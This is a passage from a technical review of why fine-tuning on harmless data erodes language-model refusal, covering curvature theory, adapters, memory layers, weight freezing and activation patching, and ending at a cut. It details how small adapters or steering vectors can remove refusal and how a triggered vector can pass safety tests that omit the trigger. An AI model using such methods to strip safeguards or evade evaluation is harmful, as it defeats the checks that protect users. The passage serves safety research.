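$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + O(t^3).$$

Under the second condition, the first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions. Under the third condition, the second term does have one, so drift along those directions grows as $t^2$. Damage depends on the square of this drift and therefore grows as $t^4$, with a leading term of at least $\gamma^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies early damage by 16, and tripling it multiplies the damage by 81. In the example with two weights, suppose the curvature along $b$ is 100. At $t = 0.1$, $b$ is 0.005 and the damage is 0.00125. At $t = 0.2$, $b$ is 0.02 and the damage is 0.02, which is 16 times as much.

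If the first step points partly along a sensitive direction, drift grows as $t$ and damage as $t^2$, so doubling the training time only quadruples the damage. Springer and colleagues argue that the quartic law, under which damage grows as $t^4$, explains why refusal can look stable for a few steps and then fail abruptly.

### Gaps in the proof

Real chat models do not meet the optimality assumption. Before fine-tuning, the standard models in Guo and colleagues' experiments answered 6 to 7 percent of harmful requests. If a model can still improve at refusing, its utility has a slope at the starting point, and fine-tuning could raise or lower that utility immediately. The damage would then include a term proportional to $t$, which would be larger than the $t^4$ term early in training.

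An appendix weakens this assumption to require only that the damage be at least as large as the quadratic formula gives, minus a cubic error. This still rules out a slope at the start, because a small step up the slope would improve the skill and break the inequality. The weaker version therefore covers models that are only locally optimal, but not models that more safety training could easily improve.

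The cubic error can also make the proof's lower limit negative in the early period that the law describes. The proof gets this limit by subtracting the error from the quartic term. The total movement of the weights grows as $t$, so the error can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for short times. At $t = 0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001. A more careful argument might close this gap, perhaps by using the fact that the KL divergence is never negative, but the paper does not include one.

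The sensitive directions can also rotate during training. To cover this case, the paper subtracts another term that grows as $t^2$, so the result holds only if the coupling is stronger than the rotation. Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable", but their argument supports this only when all these conditions hold.

### What the experiments confirm

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows five of the datasets. "Full" means all the weights could change.

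| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Alpaca, examples chosen to cause harm | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

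Fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems made Qwen much more harmful but hardly affected Llama. The Llama adapters trained on mathematics and on conversation summaries scored slightly lower for harmfulness than the original model, although the paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

To test for low-rank sensitivity, the researchers estimated the Fisher information from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature. Some concentration was unavoidable, because they compressed the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers and 100 examples can produce curvature in at most 100 of those dimensions. The steep fall in curvature within those 100 dimensions is better evidence of low-rank sensitivity.

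They also put each model's actual weight change into the quadratic formula. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the bad-advice and harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but it failed to flag the Alpaca examples chosen to cause harm. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The score also rises with the size of the weight change, so its success may partly reflect which datasets changed the weights most.

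These results give some support to the quadratic formula but do not test the quartic law, because the researchers neither tracked damage over training time nor measured $\gamma$. The third condition requires only the product $Hg$, which researchers can approximate by comparing the gradient at the start with the gradient a tiny step away. Springer and colleagues say the necessary second derivatives take too much compute, but that is true only of the full matrix $H$.

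### Refusal outvoted at the output

Guo and colleagues argue that the failure occurs near the model's output. In their account, the model learns representations of harmful content during pretraining, and safety training connects those representations to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disrupts this connection but leaves the representations largely intact.

They also began by estimating the Fisher information, using 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions paired with correct answers. They looked at the 64 sharpest directions in each part of the network. The sharpest accounted for 0.491 of the curvature for refusals and 0.271 for science answers. In one of the last layers, the shares were 0.718 and 0.223.

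Safety therefore appears more concentrated than general ability, although the choice of examples may exaggerate the difference. GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and refusals tend to resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do. Similar answers produce similar gradients, which would concentrate the curvature even if the network stored safety no differently from other abilities.

The extra safety training reduced the sharpest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then flattened the middle layers further but sharpened the last ones. In the final layer, the curvature of the MLP's output matrix rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals. In a model first trained on science questions, the same Alpaca examples raised that matrix's curvature for science answers by a factor of only 1.2.

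The rise may result from lost refusal rather than cause it. Guo and colleagues' estimate uses the gradient on a fixed refusal text, which depends on how much probability the model gives that text. If the probability of the right word falls from 99 to 90 percent, the error grows from 0.01 to 0.1. The Fisher information squares the gradient, so this small drop could raise the estimate a hundredfold. The same effect would make the model look flatter after training on refusals, but it would not by itself explain why only the last layers sharpened.

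The logit lens, a technique that converts activations from intermediate layers into scores for possible next words, provides more direct evidence. After harmless fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. For example, if refusal scores 12, compliance scores 9, and no other words matter, the model refuses with 95 percent probability. Raising the compliance score to 15 cuts this to 5 percent, even though the refusal score is unchanged.

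Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the activation after the last layer restored 96.9 percent of the gap between refusal and compliance, and they concluded that the final layer is the dominant cause. The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it into word scores, so copying it would restore nearly the whole gap wherever the damage had occurred.

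### What the model still recognises

Zhao and colleagues found that models trained to accept harmful instructions still represent them as harmful, and the same seems to hold after harmless fine-tuning. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted two directions from Llama 3 8B, one for the harmfulness of a request and one for compliance. After harmless fine-tuning, harmful requests projected much more strongly onto the compliance direction, while their projection onto the harmfulness direction barely changed. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups.

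*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) extends the result for harmful training to three code-writing models. Simple classifiers applied to the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, although the models complied with the vast majority of the harmful ones.

Even so, the original safety mechanism may not be intact. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that base models with no safety training separate the two kinds of request almost as well as chat models do. The surviving separation may therefore reflect knowledge from pretraining that certain topics are dangerous, rather than anything safety training added.

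Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, that fine-tuning leaves safety mechanisms structurally intact. They measured models' loss (how poorly they predicted the text) on a set of harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. The losses before and after had correlations of 0.77 to 0.99, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 for general instructions. But correlation doesn't detect a shift that affects all the examples equally, and a general rise in compliance could produce such a shift. The result shows that fine-tuning changed little about which harmful examples the models predicted better than others, which is only indirect evidence about refusal.

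The logit lens result is better evidence for the refusal signal because it tracks the words that begin a refusal. Guo and colleagues found that starting the model's reply with an apology cut attack success from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. Adding the apology didn't change the weights, so these models could still complete a refusal once it had begun. However, a refusal is the natural continuation of an apology for almost any language model.

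### Do some harmless examples do more damage?

A popular explanation is gradient conflict, meaning that a few unusual examples push the weights in directions that oppose safety. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning.

| Model | Random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
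|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Guo and colleagues found that random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples all broke refusal, and they describe the damage as comparable. But choosing low-conflict examples reduced attack success by 9 to 29 points in five of the six comparisons, so conflict makes the damage worse even though it isn't necessary for it.

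Harmless fine-tuning probably weakens refusal because nearly all the examples show a user asking for something and the assistant providing it, and none shows a refusal. Whatever the topic, each example raises the score of words that begin a helpful answer. *DataShield* likewise attributes the rise in compliance to the combined effect of all the training examples, though some contribute more than others. Open-ended questions did more damage than other kinds, and their answers tended to be longer. A model that keeps learning from ordinary requests would train mostly on examples of this kind.

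The choice of examples can matter a great deal under gentler training. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 3B on random Alpaca examples gave a harmfulness score of 1.76, while examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data gave 3.70. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies the same idea to a much larger dataset, removing the 20 percent of examples whose gradients align most closely with unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues' recipe may do so much damage with any data that the choice of examples makes little difference.

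### Why a few refusals repair the damage

If harmless training mainly makes compliance stronger than a refusal signal that still exists, a small amount of safety training should be enough to make refusal the stronger of the two again. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0 percent after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did the same after training on 5,000.

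In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues trained ten times on a single example, a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks. The table shows attack success rates before and after this repair in models fine-tuned to write database queries.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
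| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

They explain the result by the shape of the gradient. In each weight matrix, the gradient from one refusal lay mostly along a few directions, with the top 20 accounting for 86 to 95 percent of its squared size. These directions overlapped strongly with those of the gradient averaged over 256 refusals, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on one general refusal therefore changes the weights in nearly the same way as training on a large and varied set.

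The wording of the refusal still mattered. On a Llama 2 model trained on harmful answers, general refusals cut the attack success rate from 95.2 percent to almost zero, but a refusal specifically about malware only cut it to 16.4 percent.

After the repair, all three models in the table refused more than they had originally. Performance on database queries and general knowledge held up, but such tests do not measure over-refusal. Guo and colleagues' repairs also lowered accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions by 11 to 13 points in two of the models after 50 safety examples.

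A model might learn to refuse quickly from scratch, so fast repair alone does not prove that any of its earlier safety training survived. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) therefore compared the first round of safety training with a second round, given after further training had weakened the model's safety. The second round worked substantially faster, which suggests that some effect of the first had lasted.

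### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts hold that safety is sensitive to only a few directions, but they differ over how sharp those directions are. Springer and colleagues describe alignment as lying in sharply curved directions, whereas Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the curvature about a hundred times flatter. Part of this conflict comes from different comparisons. Springer and colleagues showed that a few directions in finished chat models are much sharper than the rest, but did not compare those models with earlier versions, as Guo and colleagues did. A model can become flatter overall while its remaining curvature stays concentrated in a few directions.

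If the hundredfold flattening is real, the quadratic formula predicts that the same movement along those directions does a hundred times less damage. Models with extra safety training still collapsed, but the formula covers only small changes, and a jump in attack success from 0 to 85.7 percent is large. Researchers could settle the question by estimating the Fisher information before and after safety training, using answers that each model generates itself rather than fixed refusals.

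They also disagree about whether harmless training pushes the model towards compliance from the first step, or leaves safety intact at first and moves the weights towards safety-critical directions later. The "drift" and "routing" explanations are compatible, because every change in output routing is a change in weights.

Abrupt failure fits both possibilities. Huang and colleagues show that if a model gives a safe answer with probability $p$, a small change to its word scores changes that probability in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. A steady push would therefore seem harmless at first and have about 25 times more effect by the time $p$ fell to 0.5, even if the weights moved in a straight line.

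Measuring the gap between the refusal and compliance scores avoids this problem, and researchers could do so after each of the first few training steps. At a constant learning rate, doubling the number of steps should double the change in the gap if the cause is a direct push, and quadruple it if the cause is bending. Guo and colleagues report results only after the full run on 100 examples, when refusal had already collapsed.

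A second experiment could test where in the network refusal is lost. Researchers could take a model that has lost its refusals and restore the original weights in the last MLP layers only. Separately, they could undo only the part of the weight change that lies along the sharpest safety directions throughout the network. Recovering refusal with the first repair but not the second would favour the routing account, and the opposite result would favour Springer and colleagues' account.

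## Can a small learning module reach these directions?

In most experiments on fine-tuning with harmless data, training could change every weight, but a confined module can alter refusal or character only through what it adds to the residual stream. Where and how often the module writes matters much more than its size for whether a behaviour changes everywhere.

### Three conditions for a global change

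Suppose that on input $x$ a module adds

$$w(x) = g(x)\,v$$

to the stream. Here $v$ is a direction of length one, and the number $g(x)$ is how strongly the module writes on that input. If $d$ is the direction for some behaviour, such as the refusal direction, the module's push on the behaviour is

$$g(x)\,(v \cdot d),$$

where $v \cdot d$ is the projection of $v$ onto $d$. For the push to change the behaviour on nearly every input, three conditions must hold:

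- **Direction:** the module can write a $v$ with a large projection onto $d$.
- **Coverage:** $g(x)$ is well away from zero, and has the same sign, on most inputs.
- **Persistence:** later layers don't cancel the push.

In many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Suppose harmful requests have a projection of 10 onto the refusal direction, and the model refuses whenever the projection is above 5. A random vector typically has 1/64 of its length along any given direction, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. A module that writes a random vector of length 8 therefore moves the projection by about 0.125, and the model keeps refusing. The random vector would need a length of about 320 to stop the refusals. A trained module can write a vector that points directly opposite the refusal direction, so a length of 8 lowers the projection from 10 to 2, and the model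 complies.

Suppose the module writes that trained vector on only 2 percent of prompts. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 20 lose 8 points of projection and 980 lose nothing. The average change is 0.16, almost the same as for the random vector, which changed no answers, but this module changes 20. An average shift can therefore hide a complete loss of refusal on a few subjects.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measures how often Llama 3.1 8B follows a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer. The base model did so 18 percent of the time. At a single layer, adding the average shift that instruction fine-tuning had caused raised the rate to 87 or 88 percent. Adding a random direction of about the same length left it at 17 or 18 percent.

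The conditions also apply to modules that train a sparse set of existing weights. A matrix that writes to the stream multiplies each of its columns, which is a vector, by a number that depends on the input. Training the 4,096 weights of one column is enough to write in any direction, and those are 0.00005 percent of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model. The same number of weights scattered across the network might reach far fewer directions, since each one writes to only one number in the activation.

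### What an adapter writes

LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} (a_j \cdot x)\, b_j.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of terms in the sum, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Each row $a_j$ of $A$ measures something about the input, and the matching column $b_j$ of $B$ is the vector that the adapter adds to the output in response. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

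Each term has the form $g(x)v$, where $a_j \cdot x$ sets the strength. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore interprets LoRA as conditional steering, and *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes rank-1 adapters in image generators the same way.

An adapter on a matrix that writes to the stream easily meets the direction condition, because training can point $b_j$ in any direction. Some newer designs, such as *LARA* (2026), add the low-rank term directly to the stream instead of to a weight matrix.

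Adapters on other matrices act through frozen weights, but this may not limit them much. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared small changes to an MLP's weights with small shifts in its activations. To a first approximation, shifting the MLP's input can reproduce the effect of changing every matrix except the last, and shifting its output can reproduce the effect of changing the last. They then trained small modules that adjust the stream after each layer. Training 0.04 percent of the parameters this way came within 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The tests measured task performance, so they show how expressive such modules are but not whether the modules change refusal.

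An adapter is less certain to push refusal in the same direction on every input. It is always active, but $a_j \cdot x$ could be positive on some inputs and negative on others, which would strengthen refusal for some requests and weaken it for others. To push consistently, $a_j$ has to respond to something that nearly all inputs share. If activations have a large common component, training can achieve this by pointing $a_j$ along it.

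Measurements of refusal show that ordinary adapters can meet all three conditions. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports how often seven models complied with harmful requests after LoRA training on harmless examples. Qwen 2.5 14B's compliance rose from 0 to 100 percent after 10 examples, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 30 to 100 percent after 5. After 200 examples, six of the models complied every time, and Gemma 2 9B complied 68 percent of the time.

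These effects are much larger than those Springer and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 3B, where adapters trained on mathematics left harmfulness almost unchanged. The difference may come from the training settings or from how each study judged the answers. Harmful training data has a more predictable effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), standard LoRA training on such data raised attack success above 70 percent in the models tested.

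Placement may matter too, as it may have done for Qwen3.8 27B in Domingues and colleagues' tests.

### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank 1, adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have about 3 million trainable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to a handful with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts by splitting each weight matrix into its main patterns. The columns of $V$ are the input patterns the matrix responds to most, the columns of $U$ are the directions it writes in response, and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. The update is

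$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i P_i\right)V^{\top}.$$

The researchers kept two patterns per matrix, so each $P_i$ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training changes only the coefficients $c_i$, which many matrices can share.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and training made solutions with the correct final answer more likely. With 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, it solved 91 percent of the test problems, and with 120 it solved 95 percent. Models trained to copy written solutions reached only 83 and 84 percent with the same numbers of parameters.

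The gain is less certain than the final score, because the paper reports the untrained model's score as 76 percent in its text and 88.2 percent in a table. Training on harder problems provides firmer evidence. The average score over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training.

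Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. They also explain that reinforcement learning needs so few parameters because the model learns only from whether an attempt succeeded, while a model that learns to copy written solutions also has to absorb all their irrelevant details. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score, so tiny updates may have more effect as models grow.

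Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) extended the method to ten models from four families. When they trained four or fewer parameters, they could replace gradient training with a search that tries values and scores the results. The search generally matched or beat reinforcement learning while using about 30 percent of the training compute, with the clearest advantage in the Qwen 7B models.

Both studies covered only mathematics, so they show that tiny updates can have a large effect on a skill, but not that they can have one on safety. Refusal may be harder to reach, because TinyLoRA can write only along two directions fixed in advance in each matrix, and these may have little projection onto the refusal direction. It could still affect refusal indirectly, by changing the inputs to the frozen parts of the network. Neither study measured refusal before and after training, which would show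 whether it changes.

### Adapters that act like one vector

Many adapters have room for dozens of directions per matrix but mainly use one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied cases in which a model draws a general conclusion that its training examples never state. For example, Gemma 3 12B learned to pick the riskier of two options from examples that didn't label which was riskier, and it could then describe itself as risk-seeking.

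An adapter on a single layer did as well as adapters on all layers for this task. Although the adapter had rank 64, its outputs lay almost entirely along one line. Wang and colleagues recorded its output at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between these 40 vectors were nearly all close to 1 in absolute value.

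This is good evidence that $v$ is constant but weaker evidence about $g(x)$. Cosine similarity ignores length, and its absolute value ignores sign, so the adapter could have added $v$ strongly on one text and weakly, or with the opposite sign, on another. The researchers therefore extracted the average direction and added it as a fixed vector, which reproduced part of the adapter's effect, with more variable results. Vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task without a hidden trigger. But for two of the tasks, the researchers added the vector only at particular code words, so it was not a constant addition to all text.

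Adapters can also do more than a fixed vector. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a gap between fixed vectors and full training when models are trained for mathematical reasoning, and suggests that adding the same vector at every token may partly explain it.

A single direction is enough to produce emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues induced it with one rank-1 adapter, and Rao and colleagues used the same design, with a scaling factor of 256, for part of their work on realignment. That factor multiplies the adapter's output, so an adapter with few parameters can still add a vector of large magnitude to the residual stream.

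### Constant shifts after narrow training

Narrow training tends to shift a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts, some had become misaligned through training on bad advice, and others had been trained to express a love of cats or to withhold a secret word. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens.

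These averages revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers added the difference to a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with investment tips. An AI agent with access to the differences identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for the best agent that could only chat with them.

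Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by making baking-related text more likely in every context. They tested this by resetting the activations along the shift to their original values. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models, and predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them.

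An average can differ from zero even if the individual shifts vary widely, so these results don't show that the push is the same on every input. The first few tokens of a text also give the push little context to depend on. Later positions generally carried less information about the training.

The false-fact models had each trained on 40,000 documents, but adding just 4,000 samples of ordinary text made the traces much weaker. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A module that learns from a wide range of users might therefore develop only a weak constant shift, while one that learns from a single user or company would be more likely to develop a strong one.

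The overfitting explanation could also apply to harmless fine-tuning, where the assistant complies in nearly every example. The method for reading the traces mainly looks for words related to a subject, so it could miss a constant shift towards compliance.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the average shift in activations from fine-tuning is harmful by itself. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, measured the shift, and added a magnified copy of it to the original models' activations. The table shows the share of harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that received a coherent harmful answer.

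| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original plus fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Shifts from training on secure code had no comparable effect, which indicates that disturbing the model does not alone explain the harm. The benchmark consists of openly harmful requests, so the vectors weakened refusal as well as changing the models' character.

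At its original size, however, the shift gave Qwen3.5 27B a harmful-answer rate of only 0.3 percent, compared with 19.8 percent for the fine-tuned model. A moderately magnified copy raised the rate to 37 percent, and a much larger one made nearly all the answers incoherent. The fine-tuned model's behaviour must therefore depend partly on something this fixed vector lacked. This could be a shift that varies with the question, as Li and colleagues' results on similarity to the training prompts would suggest. The researchers also added the vector at only a few layers and for only part of each reply, whereas fine-tuning acts throughout.

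### Whether later layers compensate

A shift in activations at one layer often carries through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examines vectors trained to improve reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B. Vectors added at most layers caused similar shifts in the final activations. But Cao and colleagues found that the same kind of shift had almost no effect at some layers, so a module's effect can depend on which layer it is added to.

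The frozen layers can also produce conditional behaviour from a vector that is always added. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make Gemma act riskily only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. They added it at the last token of every prompt, even those without the trigger, and the model still behaved as trained on nearly all new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to have changed which parts of the earlier text the last token attended to. A module could therefore add the same vector to every prompt and still pass a safety test that doesn't contain the trigger.

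Further training can restore a behaviour even while the original edit remains in place. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to suppress the refusal direction, which cut the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. After full fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, of which about 0.1 percent contained refusals, the rate rose to 61 percent. After reinforcement learning on a different dataset, it was only 7 percent.

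Training had reversed less than 1 percent of the edit in every case, so refusal must have returned some other way. The updates' projection onto the edited directions was 2.9 times as large as onto random ones. In a model of width 4,096, that would be about 1/22 of the update's length, much closer to the 1/64 expected for a random direction than to the full length.

This kind of recovery needs trainable weights elsewhere in the network. With a confined module, the other weights are frozen, so they cannot learn to counteract the push. Any correction from them must come from existing behavior, as when a reasoning model's chain of thought restores a refusal. The module could learn to refuse again, but only if its new training data rewarded refusing.

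### How a memory layer limits coverage

A memory layer replaces the feed-forward network in one or more layers with a large table of slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model reads it, and a value, which determines what it contributes. The layer turns the current activation into a query and compares it with the keys. It then reads the $k$ slots that match best and averages their values, giving more weight to better matches:

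$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} s_i v_i.$$

The weights $s_i$ add up to 1, and slots outside the top $k$ contribute nothing. A gate that depends on the input then rescales $y$, and a final matrix converts the result to the width of the stream.

In Lin and colleagues' model, the memory table had a million slots, and the model read 32 of them per token in each of four parallel lookups. Each slot's value had 1,024 numbers and the stream had 2,048 dimensions, so a slot could write within a subspace of up to half the stream's dimensions. A random direction has about 71 percent of its length in a subspace with half the dimensions. Memory slots can therefore easily meet the direction condition, so any protection has to come from limited coverage.

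Lin and colleagues trained only the values of selected slots. They chose the slots by TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find words typical of one document. For slot $i$, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is how often the current training batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of general text, and $n_i$ is how many of those read it. Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads and there are 1,000 background batches. A slot with 50 reads that appears in 2 background batches scores 0.005 × log(1,001/3), or about 0.029. A slot with 200 reads that appears in every background batch scores 0, because log(1) is 0. Training changes the first slot and leaves the second alone.

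Updating 500 slots per step was enough to learn single facts, and some facts needed only 25. The method favoured slots that the model rarely accesses when processing general text, which avoided most of the forgetting that LoRA caused. The same selection should make it harder for an update to change refusal everywhere.

This protection could fail in two ways. The first is that many rarely read slots can together cover most prompts. If 100 slots are each read on a different random 2 percent of prompts, about 87 percent of prompts read at least one. If training pushed all the slots the same way, for instance because every new fact was presented in a compliant answer, their combined effect would be a global shift.

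The other weakness is the background text. Lin and colleagues used web text, which seldom contains the chat template that surrounds a user's message. A slot that the model reads at the template in every conversation would therefore look highly specific to the new data, and training would select it. Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the template is where a model's activations reflect its decision to refuse. The choice of background matters, since the model forgot significantly more when Lin and colleagues used the new questions themselves as the background. Including ordinary conversations and refused requests in the background would be a natural precaution.

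Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feed-forward networks in an existing chat model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with memory layers. They then trained the new layers on general instructions to repair the damage from the replacement. They also tried an alternative to TF-IDF, a score that favours slots the batch reads unexpectedly often compared with the background. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of questions, and the new score did so when the model learned from another. Full fine-tuning made the model worse at mathematics in both cases.

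Neither study measured refusal or character, and no published study appears to have done so for sparse memory training. Goyal and colleagues could have run a first test, since their model began as a chat model. The test would need to measure refusal before the new layers replace three feed-forward networks, after the repair and after learning, because the replacement itself might damage refusal. It would also need to record how often the model reads the changed slots on harmful requests, and how far the new values push along the refusal direction. If refusal survived, these records would show whether limited coverage had protected it or the training data had never pushed against it.

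## Does freezing the located weights protect refusal?

If a known set of weights carries refusal, a developer could freeze those weights and train the rest. Freezing some weights confines the update to the others, just as attaching an adapter only to the top layers of a network leaves every layer below it frozen. Experiments on freezing therefore show what confined modules can do, and they measured refusal directly, unlike the studies of tiny adapters and memory layers.

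In an early test, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on ordinary Alpaca instructions while freezing the weights that scored highest for safety. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

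Freezing the smallest set of weights, three times as large as the 3 percent that Wei and colleagues had called safety-critical, made almost no difference to attack success. Freezing two-thirds of the weights more than halved attack success after training on 10 examples, but hardly reduced it after 100. Even the benefit at 10 examples may have little to do with safety, because freezing any two-thirds of a network probably slows its training, and Wei and colleagues did not freeze randomly chosen weights for comparison. About two billion weights also remained trainable, far more than in any adapter. Wei and colleagues suspected that training had built new routes around the frozen mechanism, but they did not look for them.

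### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues did look, using activation patching, which involves copying activations from one run of a model into another and recording how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying an activation from the second run into the first makes the model answer "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carries information about the landmark. Copying activations that carry only information about language or grammar has no effect, because both are the same in the two prompts.

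Lee and colleagues patched activations between two models instead of between two prompts. They trained adapters for each of six chat models from four families on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, which nearly eliminated refusal. They then ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same text, and at one layer replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's for every token of the prompt and reply. If the fine-tuned model refuses again, its later layers can still produce a refusal from the original's activations, even though training changed those layers too.

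Refusal returned abruptly as the patched layer got deeper. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate was at most 5 percent after patching at layer 12 and between 77 and 91 percent after patching at layer 15. The recovery depth is the shallowest tested layer at which patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching at the last layer does. For Llama, it was layer 15 in all three training runs. Thresholds of a quarter and three-quarters gave the same layer. This is reassuring because *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions from patching can change with the choice of metric.

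Activations copied from the wrong prompt restored refusal less well. Llama refused at most 10 percent of harmful requests when the activations came from a harmless prompt, and about half when they came from a different harmful prompt and were copied at the middle layers. The recovery therefore depends on the content of the activations and isn't just a reaction to the disturbance of copying them in.

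In some models, a single direction doesn't capture that content. Lee and colleagues also tried restoring only the direction that explained most of the difference between the original and damaged activations. At layer 22 of OLMo 2 13B, this worked as well as restoring the full activation, and the model refused every harmful request. At layer 22 of Llama, it restored no refusals, while restoring the full activation brought back 93 percent. The comparison covers only four training runs, but it suggests that developers can't always repair refusal by restoring one direction.

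The recovery depth depended on the amount of harmful training as well as on the model. In Qwen 2.5 14B it was about layer 18 after 10 examples and layer 31 after 100, and it shifted in the same direction in all six models.

### Freezing everything up to that depth

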